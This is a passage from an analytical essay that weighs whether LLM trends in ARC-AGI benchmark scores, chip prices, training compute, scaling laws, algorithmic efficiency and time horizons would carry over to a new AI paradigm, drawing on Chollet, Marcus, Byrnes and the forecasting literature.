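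Chollet was more careful about the future than that phrase suggests. Patel asked what he would conclude if a model scored 80% within a year. Chollet doubted that an LLM would manage it, but said he would want to know how if one did. If the developers had trained it on millions of similar puzzles, he would still call the result memorisation. He also admitted that his test was imperfect and could be beaten this way. Few critics of LLMs have made such specific predictions in advance.

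### Searching for programs

Chollet's alternative treats each rule as a short computer program. For the falling squares, the program might be "in each column, move the coloured cells down until there are no empty cells below them". A search procedure builds candidate programs from a list of basic operations, runs each on the examples, and keeps those that reproduce every "after" grid exactly. Researchers call this program synthesis.

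The difficulty is that there are too many candidates, since 100 basic operations allow 10 billion possible programs of five steps. Chollet wants a neural network to guess which operations look promising, as an experienced programmer would. If the network narrows each step to five options, only 3,125 programs remain, and a computer can check them all. In January 2025, he and Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to pursue this approach.

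The approach needs few examples, and its answers are programs that people can read. But it depends on examples against which a program's output can be clearly checked, and few jobs come with them. Byrnes makes the same objection to training LLMs on checkable rewards, and it applies at least as strongly here.

LLMs can also guess candidate programs. Days after the ARC Prize launched, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. He reported solving about 50% of a public set of puzzles. Chollet had recommended using deep learning to guide a program search, and Greenblatt did this with an ordinary LLM.

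### Marcus and neurosymbolic AI

Gary Marcus reaches a similar proposal by a different route. Symbolic AI, the dominant approach before deep learning, stores facts and rules explicitly and manipulates them by logic. Marcus wants "neurosymbolic" systems that combine it with neural networks, which are better at recognising things in messy data. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes using neural networks to recognise patterns and classical techniques to plan and reason.

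Marcus's main evidence is that networks fail when a familiar problem gets bigger. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of rings between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of rings. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, his 2025 essay in *Communications of the ACM*, cites a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models still could not reliably solve such problems beyond the cases they had trained on. It also cites work at Tufts University that found the same weakness in models that control robots, while a hybrid with a symbolic planner performed better.

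Critics of the Apple study replied that the longer puzzles need more moves than a model has room to write out, and that the same models can easily write a program that solves the puzzle for any number of rings. Marcus thinks the use of such programs supports his view. In *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a 2026 Antithesis interview, he says that pure LLMs will not reach AGI without symbolic techniques and that AI companies have quietly adopted these techniques, for example in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

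If so, his alternative is much too close to current practice to support the objection. Most of the evidence about LLMs would still apply to an LLM that writes and runs programs.

### The record

On 20 December 2024, six months after Chollet's interview, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. An early version scored 75.7% on the unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles within the contest's cost limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. Earlier LLMs had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, as the rules allowed.

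By then Chollet's team was preparing ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025. According to Case and Danger, the designers removed puzzles that a computer could solve by brute force, and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. The best models, including the released version of o3, scored 3.0% in May 2025. By July 2026 the record was 92.5%. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a round-up of reactions to OpenAI's newest flagship model, reports that Astra scored 95.0%.

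ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced still pictures with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which differs from that of the earlier tests. A player's score on a level is

(human's actions ÷ player's actions)²

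with a maximum of 100%, and later levels count for more. The "human" is the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that needs twice as many moves as this person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. The organisers planned to cut off a model at five times the human's count, so a completed level would earn at least 4%. A total below 1% therefore means that a model failed most levels outright.

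These are the official scores of some leading models, on unpublished games and without Astra's more generous set-up:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50%, after rescoring |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |

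People often compare these figures with the statement that humans solve 100% of the games. Human testers did manage to finish every game, but that doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the organisers' game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible, because somebody who needs 44% more moves than the second-best player on every level would score 48%.

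### What the model may remember

GPT-6 Astra has two official scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, because ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long.

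OpenAI had complained about the official test in July. The test discarded a model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the game's record once it passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again at every turn. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and condensed the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

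Chollet partly accepted the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out software designed for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. His distinction is reasonable because software designed for a benchmark can reflect what its developers learned rather than what the model learned. When ARC-AGI-3 was new, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a hand-made harness for a game they knew, and it scored 97.1%. On an unfamiliar game it scored 0%.

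The extra memory greatly increased Astra's score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. TNW also criticises a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the figures come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

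Since then, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* has reported that Claude Opus 5 completed every level when run in the developer's general-purpose harness. If the result holds up on unpublished games, a model from July could already have saturated the test, and better software would explain much of the apparent progress since. The developer is reporting its own result, so it is only weak evidence for now.

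The Standard harness is the better measure of how fast models are improving, because it tests them all the same way. The 99.9% result is at least as relevant to premise 1, which is about what LLMs can become, because a record of the model's own reasoning is the sort of thing developers add to LLMs.

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is compatible with its score of 62.7%, because the score compares the model with the second-best of ten people, not the median. One analyst in Latent Space's round-up says the 96% covers only levels that Astra completed. The Standard run cost about $26,000, but both measures count only moves in the game, not Astra's thinking between them. On Chollet's definition, the knowledge and practice that Astra gained in training should also count against it, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much there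 was.

### How much was practice?

Chollet forecast that a leading model would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, "though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted", according to a Hacker News commenter who quotes him. It took six months. He concluded that progress was about twice as fast as he had expected, but given his caveat, the faster result could also be because companies trained their models hard for this kind of game.

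There is some evidence that Opus 5 was trained on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the puzzle format became public, and compares its score with its results on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Ning's games, Opus 5 only tied with Anthropic's Fable 5 and another developer's model, Kimi K3. It worked out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, but his results cannot show what data Anthropic used.

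Broader measures also moved less than the puzzle scores. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI found that Astra set a new record on the ECI, but within the range that the existing trend predicted. So the leap on ARC-AGI-3 probably came from both real improvement in learning unfamiliar games and practice for that kind of test. A forecaster who treated it as the pace of AI progress in general would be badly misled.

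This may partly support Byrnes, who expects LLMs to need a training course for each new kind of task. But in ARC-AGI-3, Astra still had to work out the rules of games it had not seen, which is much harder to explain by memory than writing a good essay.

### Whether the systems that passed were LLMs

In his report on o3, Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough and said that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced the same result. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought while another network judged which looked promising, which would make it a form of program search with programs written in ordinary language. On this reading, the objection's prediction came true, because LLMs had stalled and something else had solved the puzzles.

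OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, but one of its researchers, Nat McAleese, said that o3's predecessor, o1, was "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from doing more of this. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon provided a partial check by publishing its method for the reasoning model R1, which used reward training and no separate search. R1 scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-1, far below o3 but roughly double the score of the model it was built from. This improvement shows that ordinary reward training can raise scores on these puzzles.

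Chollet's narrow claim, that simply enlarging a text predictor would not solve the puzzles, has held up fairly well. GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model from February 2025 that did not reason at length, scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still lists "Base LLMs" separately from reasoning systems. His broader claim, that LLMs were an off-ramp, has not held up, because reasoning models came from the same companies within months and began as LLMs.

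Classifying o3 as an LLM or as a new paradigm doesn't help the objection. If reasoning models are LLMs, then LLMs did what Chollet doubted they could do, and premise 1 loses one of its best arguments. If they are a new paradigm, then a new paradigm arrived in 2024 and most of the trends continued. The new systems ran on the same chips, and METR's time horizon kept rising, perhaps faster than before. Someone who ignored every trend in 2023 because they expected a new paradigm would have predicted 2026 less accurately than someone who used the trends.

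The trend on ARC-AGI-1 did break, though. A straight line through the scores up to mid-2024 would have reached 80% only decades later. Trends on a single test can break suddenly even when trends in hardware and broad ability continue. The change from GPT-4o to o3 was much smaller than the one Byrnes expects, so it is only modest evidence about what a larger change would do.

#### Marcus on Astra

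Marcus's position in September 2026 has the same structure. ARC Prize reported that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the news "*extraordinarily* vindicating" because he has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He adds that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

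Gary Marcus has some claim to be right, because he complained in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) that LLMs lack world models, and Astra now appears to do better by building them. However, Astra wrote its rules as text, and no public evidence shows that it has the separate symbolic component his hybrid designs call for. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, attributed the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and later training, which is how LLMs are usually built. If a neural network that writes down rules counts as neurosymbolic, so does any LLM that does algebra, and the term no longer separates Marcus's proposal from the approach he criticises.

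The change also looks more gradual than a new component would suggest. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that a common failure in the spring was to understand the effect of one move but misunderstand the game as a whole. In July, Opus 5 was translating games into algebra, and Astra then produced rules precise enough to plan with. Models from two companies improved at the same skill within a few months of each other.

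Marcus complains that the public knows little about how Astra works. He would be largely vindicated if OpenAI had added a symbolic planner, and his critics would be if it had only scaled up its usual training. OpenAI's description supports the critics, but it is brief and nobody independent has confirmed it.

#### What they would have had to say in advance

Reclassifying a success afterwards can be honest, since scientists often learn what their own claim meant only when a surprising case turns up. But a claim that fits any result doesn't help predict the next one. In July 2025, Marcus also said he had been vindicated, in an essay about o3 and Grok 4 quoted in a post on root.sx. He said so again in January 2026, when LeCun joined a company focused on reasoning (Marcus, *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*). Yet in August 2026, he wrote in *Two critical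 updates re* that Astra's advance might prove "merely incremental".

Marcus could claim Astra as support only if he had said beforehand that no system without a separate symbolic component would master ARC-AGI-3, and whether rules written as text would count as such a component. He did commit to a related test in 2024, when he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. One of the bet's ten tasks is learning almost any new video game.

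Chollet came closer to a testable claim by giving a score and a date, and he warned that practice on similar puzzles would not count. But he did not say whether an LLM with long reasoning and reward training would still be an LLM, and OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model of that kind, three months later. His exception for practice also depends on training data that companies keep secret.

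Defenders of LLMs have to account for their predictions too. Some of them expected larger text predictors to be enough, and GPT-4.5's score is evidence against that view. To claim o3 as a success for scaling, they should have said before December 2024 that scaling included reward training and long reasoning, and what score would have shown that this approach had failed. Otherwise, "LLM" can be stretched to mean whatever the leading companies sell.

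### Solving puzzles without a large language model

Case and Danger provide a small result in favour of the symbolic side. Their program, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It searches for the program that describes a puzzle's examples most compactly, by repeatedly altering candidate programs and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on the same basic ideas that the puzzles use, guide the search. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and $0.000035 per puzzle. When they combined it with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

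AlexNot's score is far below Astra's 95.0%, but it is more than four times that of the best leading model of May 2025, and was achieved at a tiny cost. Program search therefore contributes something that LLMs of the time lacked. Case and Danger present the project as a proof of concept and do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

If two people can write a program that solves some of the puzzles without any general ability, a good score is not strong evidence of general ability in an LLM either. Cognizant's small transformer is a neural example of the same problem. It has 75 million parameters and was trained only on ARC puzzles, yet it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 set after roughly four hours on one chip. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved only about 17%. Specialised systems have evidently had more trouble keeping up as the puzzles became more complicated, which is some reason to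 think that the general models' high scores on the later tests are better evidence of general ability.

### What a perfect score would prove

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the moment AGI was created. ARC Prize disagreed. Its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that Astra represents "meaningful progress towards generalization", but that the organisers had said from the start that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. They define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are closed worlds with fixed rules, and success in them is weak evidence that a system could look after a patient or run a company.

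Chollet had already stated his standard in December 2024, which counts against the charge that he is moving the goalposts. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. So how many tests AI systems beat matters less to him than whether his team can still design another. ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. It took five years for a system to score above 80% on ARC-AGI-1, at most sixteen months on ARC-AGI-2, and six months on ARC-AGI-3 in its more generous harness.

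## Sorting today's trends by whether they would carry over

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 left their old trend in 2024, while chips went on getting cheaper and METR's time horizon went on rising. Each trend therefore needs its own verdict. The objection gives them all the same one and calls them irrelevant, a word with an exact meaning in probability theory. Evidence E is irrelevant to a hypothesis H only if learning E leaves the probability of H unchanged:

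P(H given E) = P(H)

The objection's claim is conditional on premise 1, that AGI will come from another paradigm. If N stands for that premise, the claim is that P(H given E and N) = P(H given N), where E is any of today's trends and H is any hypothesis about when AGI will arrive, what it will be able to do or how safe it will be.

### Why a shared cause is enough

Suppose a forecaster accepts N completely. She thinks chips are equally likely to get cheaper quickly or slowly over the next fifteen years. She puts the probability of AGI in that time at 40% in the quick case and 20% in the slow case, so her overall probability is 30%. New data on chip prices then raise her probability of the quick case from 50% to 80%, and her overall probability of AGI rises to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%.

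These numbers are invented, but her estimate could have stayed at 30% after she saw the data only if she had given AGI the same chance in both cases, which would mean believing that cheaper chips do nothing to speed up a new paradigm. The same applies to anything else that affects both old and new systems, such as the number of trained researchers. Calling today's trends "weakly relevant" is much easier to defend than calling them "irrelevant", and it would still be a serious criticism of many forecasts.

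Someone who isn't certain of N has another reason to pay attention to the trend in LLMs' time horizon. If the horizon keeps doubling, LLMs are more likely to become AGI themselves, which changes the probability of N and therefore the forecast.

### What makes an extrapolation sound

The definition determines whether a trend matters at all, but not how much. The philosopher of science John Norton offers a way to think about the latter. His material theory of induction, published in 2003, holds that facts about the particular subject, rather than any general rule, make an inference from old cases to new ones good or bad. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a pure element nearly always share such properties. An inference of the same form fails for wax, even if a few samples melt at 91°C, because many different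 mixtures are called wax.

On this view, whether a trend would carry over depends on whether the new paradigm would remove what has kept it going. That makes "trends usually continue" and "trends never survive a change of paradigm" equally poor arguments.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas described why an economic pattern may not hold after a change in policy. Economists had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas argued that this pattern depended on people not expecting the inflation. Once a government made higher inflation its policy, workers and firms would allow for it in wages and prices, and the pattern would disappear. In the 1970s, many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

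Lucas wanted economists to base their forecasts on things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. The equivalent for AI is to look for things that would stay the same under a new paradigm.

### Inputs: chips, power and money

The falling price of computing is the trend most likely to carry over. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos estimated in 2023 that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning. Chip makers achieve this by improving processors that do many simple multiplications at once, whatever the multiplications are for. The trend should therefore continue to benefit any system that runs well on such chips, as V-JEPA 2 does.

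Brain-like AGI might not run well on today's graphics chips, because most neurons are silent at any moment and these chips work best on large blocks of identical operations. However, Sara Hooker argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the chips that already exist. If so, a paradigm that suits today's chips is more likely to be found soon than one that doesn't.

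Byrnes relies on the fall in computing prices more than his phrase "just irrelevant" suggests. He guesses that training a human-level AGI will take about one consumer gaming card. The fastest supercomputer of 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator, could do about 36 trillion operations a second. A gaming card that cost about $1,600 in 2022 can do about 80 trillion, though at lower precision. A small team could plausibly train an AGI on one card only because prices have fallen for two decades. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also reasons from today's hardware to the next paradigm when he expects that the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs, and so thinks they could survive without people.

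Training compute has grown faster. Sevilla and Roldán estimated in 2024 that it rises 4.1-fold a year for notable models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figure. Pilz and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, drew about 300 megawatts and contained roughly $7 billion of hardware.

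Most of this growth comes from spending. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every 2.1 years, a developer with a fixed budget gains about 1.4-fold a year, which is about a quarter of 4.1-fold growth on a logarithmic scale. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Longer training runs would help explain the rest.

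Lucas's criticism applies to spending more than to any other input. Investors pay for bigger clusters because bigger LLMs have so far been better and have earned more. A new paradigm that worked just as well on one GPU would remove much of that reason, although cheap AGI might also create huge demand for chips to run it on. A paradigm that needed enormous simulations, as Silver and Sutton's proposal might, could make spending grow even faster.

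It therefore helps to separate what companies have already built from how fast they are building. A new paradigm would leave existing chips, buildings and grid connections in place, and their owners could use them for new work. The growth rate would depend on what investors believe after the change, which nobody can infer from the present trend.

### Testing "just irrelevant" against its own evidence

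Byrnes supports his claim about compute-versus-performance curves with a figure from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens, and measured how well each predicted the next token. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token in the stretch. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers near the beginning of a stretch, where there was little earlier text to use, but predicted later tokens less well.

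The curves do differ, as Byrnes says. But the figure plots prediction error against the number of parameters in the network, not computing power, so it isn't quite the right comparison for his claim.

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, made that comparison for speech. They trained both kinds of network on up to 23,000 hours of voice recordings to predict the next moments of sound. In both cases the error followed the same formula:

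error = floor + (k ÷ C)^α

C is computing power, k is a constant, and the floor is the error that no amount of computing power removes. The exponent α determines how fast the rest, the reducible error, shrinks as C grows.

| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent α | 0.167 | 0.197 |
| Cut in reducible error from doubling the computing power | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Extra computing power needed to halve reducible error | 63.5 times | 33.7 times |
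| Floor | 0.306 | 0.306 |

The LSTM and the transformer shared the form of the curve and the floor. Droppo and Elibol think the floor reflects the recordings rather than the network. The exponents differed, and the LSTM was better at small sizes. A forecaster who knew only the LSTM's exponent would have predicted that a thousandfold increase in computing power cuts a transformer's reducible error by about 68%, which is close to the figure of about 74% from the transformer's own exponent.

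It was a much worse guide to how much compute a given result would take. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of up to about 29 million parameters on text. The LSTMs needed more compute to match the transformers, and the gap widened as the target became harder. The last column below is calculated from their figures and shows how long training compute, growing 4.1-fold a year, takes to make up each gap.

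| Where they compared the networks | Extra computing power an LSTM needs | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Easy target, small models | 7.9 times | 1.5 years |
| Harder target, small models | 29 times | 2.4 years |
| Scale of leading models in 2017 | about 77 times | 3 years |
| Scale of leading models in 2023, extrapolated | about 1,300 times | 5 years |

The 2023 figure also includes a factor of 3.7 from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. This factor is the least certain, because nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how best to enlarge one.

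Someone who forecast language models in 2017 from LSTMs alone would therefore have been several years too slow. That is a substantial error, and people preparing for AGI should worry more about being too slow than too fast. But the error is limited, because the forecaster would still have predicted from the LSTM curve that larger networks and more computing power would keep reducing language models' prediction error for years, which many experts in 2017 did not expect.

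#### How far the comparison reaches

Transformers and LSTMs are both neural networks, and in this comparison both learned by the same method from the same data. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to change the learning algorithm itself, which is a much bigger step, so the comparison can't show whether today's curves would carry over. His real support for very low computing needs is his estimate of what the brain computes, which he says he won't defend in that essay.

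Studies of more designs also suggest that the shape of a scaling law seems to carry over among neural networks much better than the numbers do. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs and found that they scaled differently, and that the best design could change with size. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) found a set of scaling laws that held across several deep networks and datasets, with exponents that depended on the details.

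Improvement with scale is not guaranteed either. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) lists designs that scaled erratically and one, ALBERT, that showed negative trends. But a design that gets worse with size is unlikely to displace LLMs. Designs that could plausibly displace them should therefore scale well more often than designs in general, unless the replacement needs so little computing that scale hardly matters.

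### Algorithmic efficiency

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly training methods had improved. They found that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where these gains came from by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring the loss. Together, all the improvements they tested were worth less than a factor of ten. The larger gains came from changes whose value grows with scale, above all the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Their extrapolated total is 3,360-fold, or a halving about every 11 months, while Ho and colleagues estimated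 22,000-fold.

The efficiency trend already includes one change of network design, which accounts for a large part of it. Anyone who extends the eight-month figure into the future implicitly assumes more changes of this kind. A new design on a similar scale would therefore be part of the trend, not a reason to discard it.

The finding is also a problem for confident extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate depends on the baseline. They consider transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Compared with LSTMs, these models appear to become 63% more efficient every year, because their advantage grows with training compute, which is itself growing. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models keep a constant twofold advantage, so the growth rate is zero. The 63% rate is therefore a poor prediction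 for a new system that has not yet been compared with any other.

Small projects also gain less from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a training run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, better algorithms gave only about a 20-fold improvement, less than the 32-fold they attribute to a decade of better hardware. We should therefore not expect a new paradigm that begins with small university experiments to improve at the faster rate of larger projects.

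Results from other fields help show what is special about language models. The figures below come from the studies that Ho and colleagues review, except the two for linear programming, which are doubling times calculated from their totals.

- Image recognition: the computing power needed halved about every nine months.
- Reinforcement learning on games and simulated robots: the amount of experience needed halved every 5 to 18 months.
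- Linear programming, a standard method for planning and scheduling: software became 9 times faster between about 2001 and 2020, a doubling every six years.
- Mixed-integer linear programming, a harder version of the same problem: 50 times faster, a doubling every three and a half years.

Rapid improvement is therefore common across machine learning, not just in LLMs, which is a good reason to expect it after a paradigm change too. The rate is much less certain, though the reinforcement learning figure is the closest guide for Silver and Sutton's agents. Know-how can also carry over from one design to another. In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, and modern training techniques cut its error by 60% without making it larger.

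### Time horizons and the capabilities index

In its January 2026 revision, METR estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, although other readings of the data give a doubling time closer to four months. Over the whole period since 2019, it doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

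Developers sustain these trends by using more computing power and better methods, which would partly carry over to a new paradigm. They also train their models on many programming and mathematics tasks that resemble the tests, a practice specific to LLMs and systems built from them. A world model that learned to move a robot would not benefit from that training. The growth rates should carry over only if the replacement starts from an LLM or can quickly learn the same tasks another way.

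#### A small change that did happen

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 allows a limited test, because it was a real change in method and there is data from before and after it. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the best ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch rounds to a 90% increase. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1. The growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by about 40%.

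Someone who extended the old slope from April 2024, when the best score was 127.6, would have expected about 146 by June 2026. The actual record was 162.5, so the old trend predicted roughly half of the gain and would have reached that score about two years late. This slightly overstates how well a forecaster would have done, because Epoch calculated the slope afterwards. Still, someone who had discarded the trend would have had no particular reason to expect 146 rather than 128 or 200.

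The earlier trend also continued to hold for models without long reasoning, which Epoch finds improved by only 6 points a year. GPT-4.5, one of these models, scored 137.6 in February 2025, well below the 142.7 that o1 had reached two months earlier. The leading systems now followed a different trend, but the index still measured both kinds of model on one scale, so they could be compared.

Reasoning models may not explain all of this speed-up. The best-fitting break falls on 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first one. The early date could be an artefact, since a fit that forces two lines to meet may turn a sudden jump into an earlier bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does not force the lines to meet and finds a jump followed by progress two to three times faster, but it notes that several changes happened within the same few months. The size of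 the speed-up also depends on the index, whose points come from a statistical model and need not represent equal steps in ability.

The speed-up was also uneven. Three of Epoch's four measures accelerated, and all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no tools, showed no acceleration. This pattern fits the idea that the new method helped most where rewards were easy to check, but WeirdML had only about a year of earlier data, so a change could have gone unnoticed.

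#### Why a deeper change could differ

Reasoning models began as LLMs, so the shift to them kept almost everything that could have sustained the trend. The trend continued through that shift, but this is only weak evidence that it would continue through a change that removed most of those factors.

Image recognition offers an example of a deeper change. In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at what was in a photograph. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, mostly with hand-designed features. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, cut it to 16.4%. At the earlier pace, that drop would have taken roughly four years, although two results are too few to establish a trend. Byrnes might point out that AlexNet trained on two gaming graphics cards in less than a week.

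The input trends carried over through this change much better than the contest results did. AlexNet's basic design went back to LeCun's work in the 1980s, and the biggest change by 2012 was the greater supply of fast chips and labelled photographs. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who built it, wrote that their results could be improved simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. Someone following chip prices in 2011 would have known that large networks were becoming affordable, though not when the breakthrough would come.

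### The verdicts

In this table, "strongly" means that the trend should change expectations about the new paradigm nearly as much as it changes expectations about LLMs. "Hardly" means that it should change expectations about the new paradigm very little.

| Trend | Recent value | Condition for carrying over | World models; learning from experience | Brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | Halves about every two years | The new system runs well on mass-produced chips | Strongly | Hardly for its date, if one card is enough; strongly for how many copies could run |
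| Chips and power already in place | 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts in the largest cluster of March 2025 | Owners can give them new work | Strongly | As above |
| Growth in spending and training compute | 2.4-fold and 4.1-fold a year | Investors still expect larger systems to be better | Partly | Weakly |
| Improvement with scale | A smooth curve whose exponent varies with the design | The system is a neural network that learns from large amounts of data | The shape strongly, the exponent weakly | Unknown |
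| Algorithmic efficiency | Computing power needed halves every 8 to 11 months | Many researchers work on the new design, at large scale | Partly: rapid gains are likely, this rate is not | Weakly |
| Time horizon | Doubles every three to four months | The system starts from an LLM or learns the same tasks | Weakly | Hardly |
| ECI | Rises 14 points a year | As for the time horizon | Weakly | Hardly |

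The table leaves out the hybrids that Chollet and Marcus favour, because those systems are close enough to current practice that most of the trends should carry over at least partly.

The last two rows concern growth rates. The level of ability that LLMs have reached carries over better, because a new kind of system would have to beat them before anyone called it the leading system. LLMs keep improving, so a new approach could be promising for years without overtaking them. LLMs may also help researchers find the replacement, in which case their ability would affect when it arrives, though Byrnes expects them to be no more important to the search than earlier research tools.

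## Adjusting a forecast of when general AI arrives

A forecaster who thinks that some trends would carry over to a new paradigm and others would not still has to produce one number, such as the chance of AGI by 2036. One way is to treat "LLMs are enough" and "LLMs are not enough" as separate cases, estimate the chance of AGI in each, and average the two according to how likely each case is:

P(AGI by t) = p × P(by t, LLM route) + (1 − p) × P(by t, other route)

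Here p is the probability that the LLM lineage suffices, meaning that developers could reach AGI by extending today's models. The LLM-route term is the chance of AGI by year t if the lineage suffices, including the chance that another paradigm gets there first. The other-route term is the chance of AGI by year t if the lineage doesn't suffice.

Premise 1 of the objection amounts to setting p at or near zero. The inference is a separate claim that nothing measured on today's systems should change the last term.

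The forecaster has to use the same definition of AGI for p and for both dates, because a less demanding definition raises p and makes both dates earlier. Combining one person's p with another person's dates can therefore produce a number that isn't a forecast for any single definition.

### Setting p

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that adding computing power and data to current AI models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

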